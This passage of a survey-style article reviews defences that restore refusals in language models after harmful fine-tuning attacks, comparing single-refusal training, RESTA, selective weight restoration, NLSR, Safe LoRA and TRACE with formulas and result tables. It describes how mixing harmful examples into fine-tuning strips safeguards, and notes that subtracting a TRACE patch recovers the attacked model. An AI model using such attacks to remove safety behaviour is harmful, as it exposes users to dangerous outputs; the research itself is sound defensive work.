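| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.2% | 17.0% | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% | 99.1 | 99.1 |

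The results changed little when the attack used 1,000 harmful examples. The repair brought the three models to 0.0%, 16.4% and 11.5%, and their SQL scores fell by 0.1 points. Results for mathematics and chat summaries were similar. Fine-tuning on ten refusals, the minimum number of examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, also brought GPT-4.1 from 96.4% to 0.0% after an attack with 100 harmful examples.

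The SQL score in these experiments measures how many words a query shares with the reference query. A query with one wrong column name can score well and still fail, so the nearly unchanged scores don't prove that the queries still work. Accuracy on mathematics problems is better evidence that the model kept the skill, because the final answer has to be correct. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points after the attacks with 100 harmful examples.

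The success of safety training can depend heavily on which refusal the model is trained on. Zhang, He and colleagues repaired a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, using a different refusal each time. Each of three refusals of broadly worded requests lowered the rate to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. The exact wording seemed to matter less, since refusals written by different models worked about equally well. Adding more refusals barely improved safety but noticeably lowered the SQL score.

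The comparison with other methods is less informative because the test model was Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on SQL data alone. Its attack success rate was 15.4%, far below the 97% to 99% produced by the mixed attacks. The single refusal lowered that rate to 0.0%, compared with 2.1% for selective weight restoration and 3.3% for soft-SFT. It also added only about a minute of computing time, while selective weight restoration took 80 minutes. That is a large saving, but methods that differ by two or three points after mild damage could rank quite differently after an attack.

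### Other short repairs, and a less successful one

*When Safety Routing Breaks* provides independent evidence that a small amount of safety training can restore refusals, though only for damage from harmless data. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions broke the refusals of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and training on ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. In four repairs of Llama 3.1, scores on three general tests mostly stayed the same or improved slightly, but one model lost 10.6 points on reading comprehension.

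Guo and colleagues had much less success with soft-SFT, the supervised method that weights tokens differently by position. Their attack mixed 1,500 harmful examples with SQL data, and the repair used 6,500 training examples. The results in the table used each model's native chat template throughout, so a hidden template can't have caused the failures.

| Model | Attack success, attacked | Attack success, repaired | SQL exact match, attacked | SQL exact match, repaired |
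|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.1% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 69.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.3% | 28.7% | 69.3% | 63.4% |

Llama 2 became much safer but lost two-fifths of its SQL score. The other two models kept most of their SQL skill but still answered more than a quarter of harmful requests.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, and its attack success rate after training on a single refusal was about a third of its rate after soft-SFT. However, the studies used different harmful questions and different judges, and exact match is a stricter test of SQL than word overlap. Soft-SFT is also an imperfect stand-in for plain training on refusals, because Qi and colleagues designed its constraint to protect a model during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' results don't refute the single-refusal method, but they show that supervised repair can fail even with plenty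 of data. Neither study appears to have scored SQL by exact match after single-refusal repair, which would be the most useful check.

### Why one example might be enough

Ten updates on one question could teach the model to refuse only that question. For the model to refuse other questions too, these updates must be very similar to those that training on other refusals would produce. Zhang, He and colleagues looked for evidence of this similarity in the gradients, which determine how each update changes the weights.

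The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, $G$, and it can be split into simple pieces:

$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a direction of change and the singular value $s_i \ge 0$ gives its strength, with the strongest first. A gradient has low rank, roughly speaking, if a few pieces account for nearly all of it. The cumulative energy ratio measures how much the first $k$ pieces contribute:

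$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If the singular values are 6, 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add to 50. The first piece accounts for $36/50 = 0.72$ of the energy and the first two for 0.90. For refusals, the first 20 pieces, out of thousands of possible directions, accounted for 0.86 of the energy in Llama 2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1, 0.94 in Mistral and 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

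Some of this concentration is unavoidable. Each token adds only a rank-one term to the gradient, so a short example has a low-rank gradient. *When Safety Routing Breaks* makes a more useful comparison, between gradients from 100 refusals and 100 science questions. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. The refusal gradients were more concentrated, though this may be partly because refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do.

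Zhang, He and colleagues also compared the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient of all 256. If the columns of $U$ and $\bar{U}$ are the $u_i$ directions of the two gradients, their overlap is

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar{U} \rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}\,U,\ \text{rank}\,\bar{U})},$$

which is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. For the best general refusal, $\phi$ was 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.88 in Llama 3.1, 0.91 in Mistral and 0.94 in Qwen2.5. This fits the idea that one refusal can stand in for many. But $\phi$ ignores the sign and strength of each piece, so two gradients could score 1 and still push the weights in opposite directions.

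A more direct test was to change the weights using only the strongest pieces of the safety gradient:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. About 20 pieces were enough to restore the models' original safety. This is the best evidence for the low-rank account, because it shows that those few directions can do the repair without the rest of the gradient.

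Evidence from probes suggests that the attacked model can still recognise harmful requests, which would also help explain why a small repair is enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers of a damaged model, but compliance words gained more. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry", without any training, lowered one damaged Llama model's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% and another's from 59.6% to 2.1%. A few updates that make this opening likely again could therefore restore many refusals.

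### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang, He and colleagues add a theorem to explain why repair takes about ten epochs for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest possible value. The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. In symbols, near each point $\theta_t$ reached in training, a matrix $H$ bounds the curvature $\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}$ from above, with

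$$\lVert H \rVert_{\text{op}} \le \ell \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{tr}(H)}{\lVert H \rVert_{\text{op}}} \le r.$$

Here $\lVert H \rVert_{\text{op}}$ is the largest curvature and $r$ is roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. The second assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out places where training could stall before reaching the lowest loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) \quad \text{for some } \mu > 0.$$

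With a learning rate $\eta \le 1/(\ell r)$, every step of gradient descent then shrinks the remaining loss by at least a fixed factor:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}^* \le (1 - \mu\eta)\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^*\big).$$

The number of steps needed to bring the remaining loss below $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most proportional to

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

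The number of weights doesn't appear in this bound, so a larger model won't necessarily take longer to repair, as long as $r$, $\ell$ and $\mu$ stay about the same.

The theorem doesn't cover generalisation. In a single-refusal repair, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one question and one answer, so a model could reach the minimum by memorising that answer and still comply with every other harmful request. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its skill at the task, because the task doesn't appear in the loss. The only evidence that the model refuses other harmful requests and keeps its skill is experimental.

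The bound also doesn't predict a repair as fast as the one observed. If $r = 20$, which is about the number of gradient directions needed for repair, the upper limit on the steps needed to cut the remaining loss to a hundredth is at least 92, even in the most favourable case of $\ell = \mu$. The actual repair took ten steps, which is consistent with that limit, but the theorem leaves most of the speed unexplained.

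### Repair as unfinished safety training

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, that the original safety training was never complete. They start from the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and argue that this happens because the training signal weakens at later positions. Early tokens affect everything that follows, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

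To find where training stopped short, they compare the aligned model with its base model. At position $t$, they call a token $v$ base-favoured if

$$P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Harmful contexts had more of these tokens than harmless ones, about 45 versus 30 in the first few positions and 35 versus 25 later. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

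These counts are weak evidence of incomplete training. Probabilities add up to 1, so if two models differ, each will give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The aligned model gives base-favoured tokens a lower probability than the base model does, which could mean that safety training worked on them. The counts also rose after the researchers applied their method.

Penalising these tokens makes models safer, whichever interpretation is right. Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each token the base model favoured during generation, in proportion to the gap between the two models. To test this, they started Llama 3.1's answers with the first four tokens of a reply that complied with a harmful request. The penalty reduced the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed scores on most general tests by no more than a point or two.

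Their repair builds a similar penalty into the weights, in two stages. The first trains the damaged model for three epochs to match the aligned model's predictions on mathematics problems, which brings the two close enough for the comparison with the base model to be useful. The second runs for 15 epochs on 330 harmful examples and 5,000 mathematics problems. It combines imitation of a teacher built from the aligned and base models with the penalty

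$$L_{\text{completion}} = \lambda \sum_{v \in M} z_v^2,$$

where $M$ contains the 100 most strongly base-favoured tokens and $z_v$ is the score that the model being repaired gives token $v$ before the scores become probabilities.

Bach and colleagues tested the repair on models damaged by fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully, and their accuracy on mathematics problems.

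| Model | Harmful answers, original | Damaged | Repaired | Mathematics, damaged | Mathematics, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 72.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 21.5 |

The models seem to have kept most of what they learned from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's evaluation loss fell from 1.9 to 1.2 during fine-tuning and rose only to 1.3 after the repair. The better mathematics scores are less surprising, because the repair trained the models on problems from the same benchmark. Refusals still often failed when an attacker wrote the start of the answer. The repaired model continued harmfully in 44.5% of these cases, compared with 47.4% for the original model.

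These results show that the whole procedure works after mild, accidental damage, but not that base-favoured tokens are the reason, because the comparison left out a model repaired by plain training on refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues used one refusal and no penalty to bring Llama 3.1's score on their test to 0.0% after much stronger attacks, but the same repair left Qwen2.5 at about 10%, close to its 12.1% before the attack. In a separate test, undamaged Llama 2 answered 4.4% of harmful requests after later harmless fine-tuning, whether it had been protected by Bach and colleagues' method or by Qi and colleagues' simpler method of training the model to return to a refusal.

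### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to refuse harmful requests might also refuse harmless ones. The XSTest benchmark measures this with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. *CourtGuard* gives the example of a request that mentions how to "kill a process", which means stopping a program. XSTest also has 200 similar prompts that are unsafe, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). A good repair should raise refusals of the unsafe prompts without raising refusals of the harmless ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues used XSTest only as a source of unsafe questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the model's judgement improved or it refused indiscriminately.

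The single-refusal repair doesn't seem to make a model refuse ordinary requests. The SQL-only Llama 2 model scored 7.15 before the repair and 7.16 after it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions graded out of 10. If the repaired model had refused four of those questions and received the lowest grade for each, its average would have fallen by about 0.3. The general tests provide much less evidence about whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

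When Zhang, He and colleagues changed the weights directly with the safety gradient, the model began refusing harmless requests and its SQL score fell rapidly once the correction strength $\alpha$ exceeded 1.2. Values between about 1.0 and 1.2 restored safety and preserved the SQL score, while values below 0.8 left too many harmful answers. A defender without a trusted set of task examples would have trouble finding this narrow usable range.

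Two of the models repaired with a single refusal answered fewer harmful requests than they had before the attack. Mistral answered 17.0% after the repair, compared with 23.6% originally, and Qwen2.5 answered 10.3%, compared with 12.1%. They may have become better at recognising harm, or readier to refuse anything that resembles it. Comparing how often the original and repaired versions refuse XSTest's harmless prompts would help to tell which.

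## Can values from the original model's weights restore refusals?

A defender who still has the original model can often restore refusals from its weights, without retraining the attacked model. In the largest test, copying back at most 4% of the weights lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced the task score by 2.9%. Methods that add to every weight or rewrite whole layers have done worse after mixed attacks, often leaving most of the harm in place or badly damaging task performance.

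### The safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced the simplest version of the idea and called it RESTA. It builds on task arithmetic, in which researchers subtract one model's weights from another's and add the difference to a third model to change its behaviour. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the aligned model and $\theta_u$ those of a deliberately unaligned copy. The safety vector is

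$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_0 - \theta_u,$$

and the repair adds a multiple of it to the attacked model's weights $\theta_a$:

$$\theta_r = \theta_a + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

The justification assumes that fine-tuning made two changes at once. It added a useful task change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and subtracted some multiple $\lambda$ of the safety vector, so that $\theta_a = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$. The repaired weights are then

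$$\theta_r = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{task}} + (\gamma - \lambda)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

If $\gamma = \lambda$, the last term disappears and the model keeps both its skill and its refusals.

If a weight is 0.30 in the aligned model, 0.10 in the unaligned copy and 0.15 in the attacked model, its entry in the safety vector is 0.20. The repaired weight is 0.35 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.5$. The value 0.35 is higher than the aligned model's 0.30, but it is correct if the task needed an increase of 0.05 and the harmful data caused a drop of 0.20. If the task needed no change to this weight, the correct value is 0.30, which requires $\gamma = 0.75$. The defender can't tell which is true, and has to choose one $\gamma$ for billions of weights.

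Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unaligned copy by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This removes refusals but leaves most other abilities intact, so the difference between the two models should mainly reflect safety. They avoided using the base model from before alignment because alignment also makes a model more helpful, so the difference would contain helpfulness as well as safety.

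The researchers tested RESTA on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and mathematics. On three sets of harmful questions, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA models and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. The 5.1% figure also depended on DARE, a step that deletes a random 30% of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest to compensate. Adding the safety vector lowered task scores by an average of 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. On a fourth set of questions, which had supplied the 100 training examples, LoRA models gave harmful answers to 33.6% before the repair and 12.2% after it, compared with 2.2% for the original model.

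None of these models had been fine-tuned on harmful data. When Yang and colleagues applied RESTA with its default settings to their attacked SQL model, the harmful rate fell only from 59.6% to 56.4%. They then strengthened the safety vector by training the unaligned copy for longer and adapting more of its matrices. That brought the rate down to 0.3%, but across their models the stronger vector greatly reduced performance on three of the five tasks: Bash commands, AI-text detection and toxicity detection.

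### Why changing every weight can hurt the task

A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $V$ is that layer's part of the safety vector, the repaired layer computes

$$(W + \gamma V)\,x = Wx + \gamma V x.$$

The extra term $\gamma V x$ changes the output for every input, including database questions, unless $Vx$ happens to be zero. The way the safety vector is made does not push $Vx$ toward zero on database questions, because the unaligned copy trained only on harmful questions. Small changes can also add up. If 4,096 weights feed into one number and each changes by 0.001, that number can shift by about 4 when the inputs are around 1 and the changes all push it in the same direction.

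Yang and colleagues tested whether keeping the changes small would be enough, using a repair that could adjust all the weights but penalised large adjustments. On a Llama 2 7B model trained for toxicity detection, the task score fell from 65.5% to 48.0% within ten rounds, and the model still answered 8.3% of harmful questions. On Llama 2 13B trained for AI-text detection, the share of harmful questions answered was stuck at 13% even after 60 rounds, which they attribute to overfitting the prompts used for the repair. Limiting how many weights change seems to matter as well as limiting how much each one changes.

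### Selective weight restoration, step by step

Yang and colleagues restore a small set of weights to their values in the aligned model and leave the rest as they were after the attack. They look for a set that, when restored, returns the harmful direction, the average activation for harmful prompts, to where it was in the aligned model. Searching every possible set would take far too long, so they build one up in rounds.

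1. Run 256 harmful prompts through both models and average the activations two-thirds of the way through the layers. This gives $d_0$ for the aligned model and $d_a$ for the attacked one.
2. Compute the loss $-\cos(d_0, d_a)$, which is lowest when the two averages point the same way, and its gradient $g$ for each weight of the attacked model up to that layer. Later layers can't affect the averages, so they keep their attacked values.
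3. Select each weight for which $g \cdot (w_a - w_0) > 0$, where $w_a$ is its attacked value and $w_0$ its aligned value.
4. Of the selected weights, take the 0.2% with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, and copy their aligned values into the attacked model.
5. Measure the attacked model's average again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

The rule in step 3 checks whether restoring a weight would help. Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. The rule asks whether that movement would take the weight towards its aligned value. Suppose two weights have these values:

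| | Aligned value $w_0$ | Attacked value $w_a$ | Gradient $g$ | $g \cdot (w_a - w_0)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.4 | +0.06 | Eligible: copy 0.30 back if the gradient is large enough |
| Weight B | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.6 | −0.18 | Keep 0.50 |

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should increase. An increase moves A back towards its original value of 0.30 but moves B further from its original value of 0.20. Restoring B would therefore move it in the harmful direction, so it keeps its new value, even though fine-tuning moved it twice as far as A and its gradient is larger.

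A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a weight, but copying back the original value can change the weight a lot. The method therefore works in small rounds, so it can correct its estimates along the way. At 0.2% of the weights per round, 20 rounds can restore at most 4%.

The choice of prompts matters little. Yang and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 256 to 16 and, in a separate test, the kinds of harm from 14 to two. Each change had only a small effect on the harmful rate. They attribute this to the model's activations, which by this depth mostly record that a prompt is harmful, with less detail about the kind of harm. Measuring at a later layer made the models slightly safer but took longer, because there were more weights to search.

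### Protecting the task score

Restoring even a few weights can remove some of the skill, so the defender tests the model on its task after five rounds. If the score has dropped by less than 5%, the repair continues for up to 15 more rounds and stops early if the drop passes 5%. If the score has already dropped by 5% or more, the defender starts again with an extra step in every round.

This extra step applies the same sign rule in reverse. Its target is the attacked model's average activation on 256 ordinary prompts from the fine-tuning data, since that model does the task well. The step then returns 20% of the restored weights to their attacked values, choosing those that bring the average activation closest to the target.

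A provider usually has no reliable test of a customer's task, so it can't decide when to use the extra step or when to stop. In Yang and colleagues' method, the provider instead assumes that the score never drops and runs all the rounds.

The extra step was necessary for only nine of their 125 models. Repairing those nine without it increased the largest loss of task score from 3.1% to 4.8% and changed the harmful rate by at most 2.3 points. This suggests that providers don't lose much by leaving it out. But the nine reruns don't show how many of the other 116 models depended on the rule that stops the repair at a 5% loss.

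### Results on 125 models

The 125 models come from Yang and colleagues' attack and filtering experiments, which combined five aligned models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful data. On average, the repair lowered the harmful rate from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced the task score by 2.9% relative to the score before the repair. The loss was under 1% for 30 models and over 4.5% for 15.

These averages include models trained on clean data, many of which needed little or no repair. The next table covers only the models attacked with 1,500 harmful pairs, which answered between 40.6% and 64.0% of harmful questions before the repair. It shows the percentages they answered afterwards.

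| Task | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| AI-text detection | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Bash commands | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Chat summaries | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| *Aligned model, before fine-tuning* | *4.6* | *0.0* | *0.0* | *11.7* | *2.4* |

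The Llama 2 models didn't quite return to their original 0%. Yang and colleagues think restoring perfect refusals would require a search that finds more of the relevant weights. Models fine-tuned on the two classification tasks also stayed more harmful after the repair, because their task scores fall more easily when weights change, so the repair has to stop sooner. The worst case was Mistral fine-tuned on toxicity detection, which ended up less safe than the original model on these questions and answered 47.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 35.5% before fine-tuning.

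The method also worked on three later models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. It fully restored the original safety of the two Llama models but not of Qwen2.5, although Yang and colleagues say it did so for all three. Qwen2.5 answered 50% or more of harmful questions after the attack, and the method reduced this to between 4.3% and 5.1%, about twice the original 2.4%.

Restoring so few weights can work, even though Wei and colleagues couldn't protect refusals by freezing 67% of the weights, because no training follows the restoration. When weights are frozen, training can still remove refusals by changing the others. Yang and colleagues also choose weights by their effect in the attacked model, so their search can find a new pathway that the attack created. Their measurements support this explanation. The harmful direction's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.58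 in the attacked Llama 2 7B models and 0.99 after the repair.

Several repaired models answered fewer harmful questions than their originals. Yang and colleagues count this as a bonus, and explain it by the average activation for harmless prompts moving closer to the one for harmful prompts. In Mistral, the similarity between the two was 0.81 originally, 0.57 after fine-tuning and 0.92 after the repair. This shift might also make models refuse more harmless prompts. The task scores wouldn't show this, because SQL questions and chat summaries rarely sound dangerous.

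Adding refusals to the training data remains a strong alternative to selective restoration. For the AI-text detection task, Yang and colleagues added as many refusals as there were harmful pairs. With 1,500 of each, selective restoration gave a lower harmful rate on four of the five models, and the difference was large on Llama 2 7B (0.1% against 11.7%). But all five models scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher on the task after training with refusals than after selective restoration.

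The repair is also slow. It took about 20 minutes for a model with 2 billion weights, 80 for 7 billion and 170 for 13 billion. Moving the selection of weights onto a graphics processor cut these times to 10, 47 and 103 minutes, and the 32-billion-weight model took 230. Each model needs only one repair, but a provider with thousands of customers would have to repair a model for each of them. In tests by Guo and colleagues, RESTA took about a tenth as long on Gemma 2 9B. They also found both methods much less reliable when the defender didn't know the attacker's template.

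### Copying from an exaggerated aligned model

NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment) also copies selected values into the damaged model, but it takes them from a model that should be safer than the original. Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR* (2025), start with two LoRA adapters for the same base model. One comes from supervised safety training, with weights $W_0$, and a safer one comes from preference training such as DPO, with weights $W_a$. They continue past the safer one in the same direction:

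$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a weight that rose from 0.20 to 0.30 between the two adapters becomes 0.39. The resulting reference model refused nearly all harmful requests and kept most of its general ability.

They then look for the entries in the adapter's matrices that matter most for safety. For each matrix, they find a low-rank approximation that gives nearly the same outputs on a set of safety examples, then pick the 20% of entries with the largest values in that approximation. After fine-tuning, they compare these entries with the reference model's, layer by layer. Layers that differ more are more likely to receive the reference values, and about half the layers stay unchanged. The procedure takes about three minutes and involves no further training.

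Yi and colleagues tested NLSR on mixed attacks. They aligned Llama 3 8B themselves, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 film-review examples with harmful fractions from 0.01 to 0.3. On average, NLSR reduced harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8%, while task accuracy stayed at about 95%. On mathematics problems with a harmful fraction of 0.05, it reduced harmful answers from 53.2% to 15.4% and raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6%.

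NLSR preserved the skill, but the model still answered a fifth of harmful requests and so still needs repair. The original alignment probably contributed to this, since it used only 2,000 examples. NLSR's results also depended on how the model had been aligned. When the model had been aligned by supervised training alone, NLSR lowered the harmful rate only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

The harmful rate depends on both where the reference values are copied and where they come from. In the film-review test with a harmful fraction of 0.05, copying them into randomly chosen entries lowered the rate from 56.6% to 46.1%, while copying them into the entries chosen by the method lowered it to 20.4%. In a separate test, the news-sorting models gave 44.4% harmful answers without the exaggeration and 29.9% with it.

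### Projecting the update and merging models

Safe LoRA changes the LoRA update itself, and tries to keep only the part that agrees with alignment. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute a matrix $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$ for each layer. They usually take the published chat model as aligned and the published base model as unaligned, so they need no data. They then project the layer's LoRA update $\Delta W$ using

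$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

If the cosine similarity between a layer's $\Delta W$ and $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ is below a chosen threshold, the projected update replaces the original. Other layers keep their full update. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting about 11% of layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

If $V$ is square and invertible, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing, so the formula can only have an effect where $V$ has lower rank. Hsu and colleagues also offer a shortcut, $C = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, which is about 250 times faster to compute. It isn't a true projection, since it strengthens or weakens each direction according to how prominent it is in $V$, but it worked slightly better. After an attack with 100 harmful examples and no task data, the average harm rating on a scale from 1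 to 5 was 1.06 with the shortcut and 1.18 with the exact formula. The shortcut also left the model better at general conversation, with a score of 6.34 out of 10 against 5.96. In a mixed attack, with 100 harmful examples among 1,000 chat summaries, Hsu and colleagues report that Safe LoRA reduced the harm and preserved the quality of the summaries.

Safe LoRA assumes that the part of an update that agrees with alignment is safe. Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing this part also reduces harm, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because some of the harm must then lie in the part that Safe LoRA would keep. Safe LoRA also did poorly in Yi and colleagues' tests. On mathematics, it left 45.0% of answers harmful and cut accuracy from 51.0% to 27.2%. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler version that keeps the part of the update inside the estimated safe directions and shrinks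 the rest instead of removing it.

Model fusion combines the aligned model with one or more fine-tuned ones. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) first applies a mask $m$ to each fine-tuned model's changes, then merges what is left into the aligned model. For a single fine-tuned model, this is

$$\theta_r = \theta_0 + c\; m \odot (\theta_a - \theta_0),$$

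where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $c$ sets the strength. If $c = 1$ and an entry of the mask is 0, the weight returns to its aligned value; if the entry is 1, it keeps its attacked value. With a mask of zeros and ones, fusion is therefore the same operation as selective restoration, with a different way of choosing the weights. It also allows values between 0 and 1, and can merge several task models at once.

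A more recent method uses the refusal direction, the pattern in the activations that goes with refusing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes this direction from the aligned model and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights with a single formula. It reports that models fine-tuned for specialist fields became much safer and kept their skills. Such models have usually lost much less of their safety than models trained on harmful answers.

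### Merging methods against mixed attacks in 2026

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent comparison on mixed attacks in *TRACE*. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on three tasks, each mixed with harmful examples, and then applied several repairs. One was SafeDelta, another projection method, which suppresses the parts of an update that seem to affect safety. The table shows their results for Llama. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by the task score.

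| Repair | Chat summaries | SQL | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 / 47 | 80 / 76 | 88 / 40 |
| RESTA | 87 / 48 | 79 / 76 | 79 / 43 |
| Safe LoRA | 17 / 8 | 7 / 49 | 8 / 33 |
| SafeDelta | 2 / 37 | 2 / 69 | 2 / 2 |
| TRACE | 0 / 47 | 2 / 77 | 0 / 40 |

RESTA left the skill intact but barely made the model safer. EnchTable, a newer method that also adds a safety vector, did about the same. The projection methods removed most of the harm, but Safe LoRA ruined the chat summaries and SafeDelta ruined the mathematics. The effects on these skills were less predictable on Qwen. SafeDelta lowered the SQL score from 77 to 61 but raised the mathematics score from 59 to 78, possibly because it undid some damage that fine-tuning had done to the original model's mathematical ability.

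Increasing RESTA's strength doesn't solve the problem, because it also damages models trained on harmless data. Li and colleagues applied the same strength to two Llama models, one trained only on harmful examples and one trained only on chat summaries, as a provider with a single setting would have to. As they increased the strength, the harmful model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the summary model's score fell from 50.4 to 6.3.

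Their own method, TRACE, also adds a fixed set of numbers to the weights, but it learns them by training. It starts with a copy of the original model and alternates between two steps. The first step trains the copy on one batch of harmful examples and one batch of ordinary ones, so the copy gradually becomes more damaged. The second holds the copy fixed and trains a LoRA patch to make it refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones as before. The patch is therefore trained to repair many degrees of damage. The provider then adds this patch to every customer's model. Training the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it takes less than half a second.

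Training the patch against many degrees of damage was essential. The full method brought the share of safe answers to 100%, compared with 16% for a patch trained only on the undamaged model and 9% for one trained only on the most damaged copy. The patch also doesn't preserve other abilities automatically, since leaving out the ordinary examples produced a model that repeated the same few tokens.

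The comparison also included the single-refusal repair, which had reduced Llama 3.1's unsafe answers to 0% in tests by its developers, Zhang, He and colleagues. Here it preserved the skills but left between 53% and 67% of Llama's answers unsafe. The attacks in the two sets of tests used different harmful data and training settings, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Still, the result casts doubt on whether one refusal is enough after every mixed attack.

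TRACE has the best results in this comparison, but Li and colleagues trained it on one fixed refusal sentence and tested it on clearly harmful requests, so they don't know how it handles borderline ones. It still worked well when they varied the number of epochs from 5 to 30, but they didn't vary the learning rate. They also didn't compare it with selective weight restoration, the comparison a defender would most want to see.

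### The original model and other requirements

All these methods require a trustworthy original model with the same architecture as the attacked one. Subtracting or copying a weight makes sense only if it plays the same role in both models. This is generally true when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, but it isn't true of models trained separately, even if their architectures are identical. The original must also be safe, since these methods can only restore behaviour it already has. A defender should therefore get it directly from the developer.

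| Method | Requirements besides the original model |
|---|---|
| RESTA | Harmful question-answer pairs, to make the unaligned copy |
| Selective weight restoration | Harmful prompts; task data and a task test for the optional step |
| NLSR | A less aligned version of the model and some safety examples |
| Safe LoRA | The base model or an unaligned copy |
| TRACE | Harmful question-answer pairs, refusals and ordinary examples |

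A fine-tuning provider can easily meet most of these requirements. RESTA's safety vector and the TRACE patch are easier to share than the other repairs, because each is made once for an original model and works on any model fine-tuned from it. A developer could publish either one with an open model for adopters to use. But Li and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the TRACE patch and the repaired weights private. Anyone who had both could subtract the patch from the weights and recover the attacked model.

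## Can pruning, perturbing or quantising the weights remove the harm?

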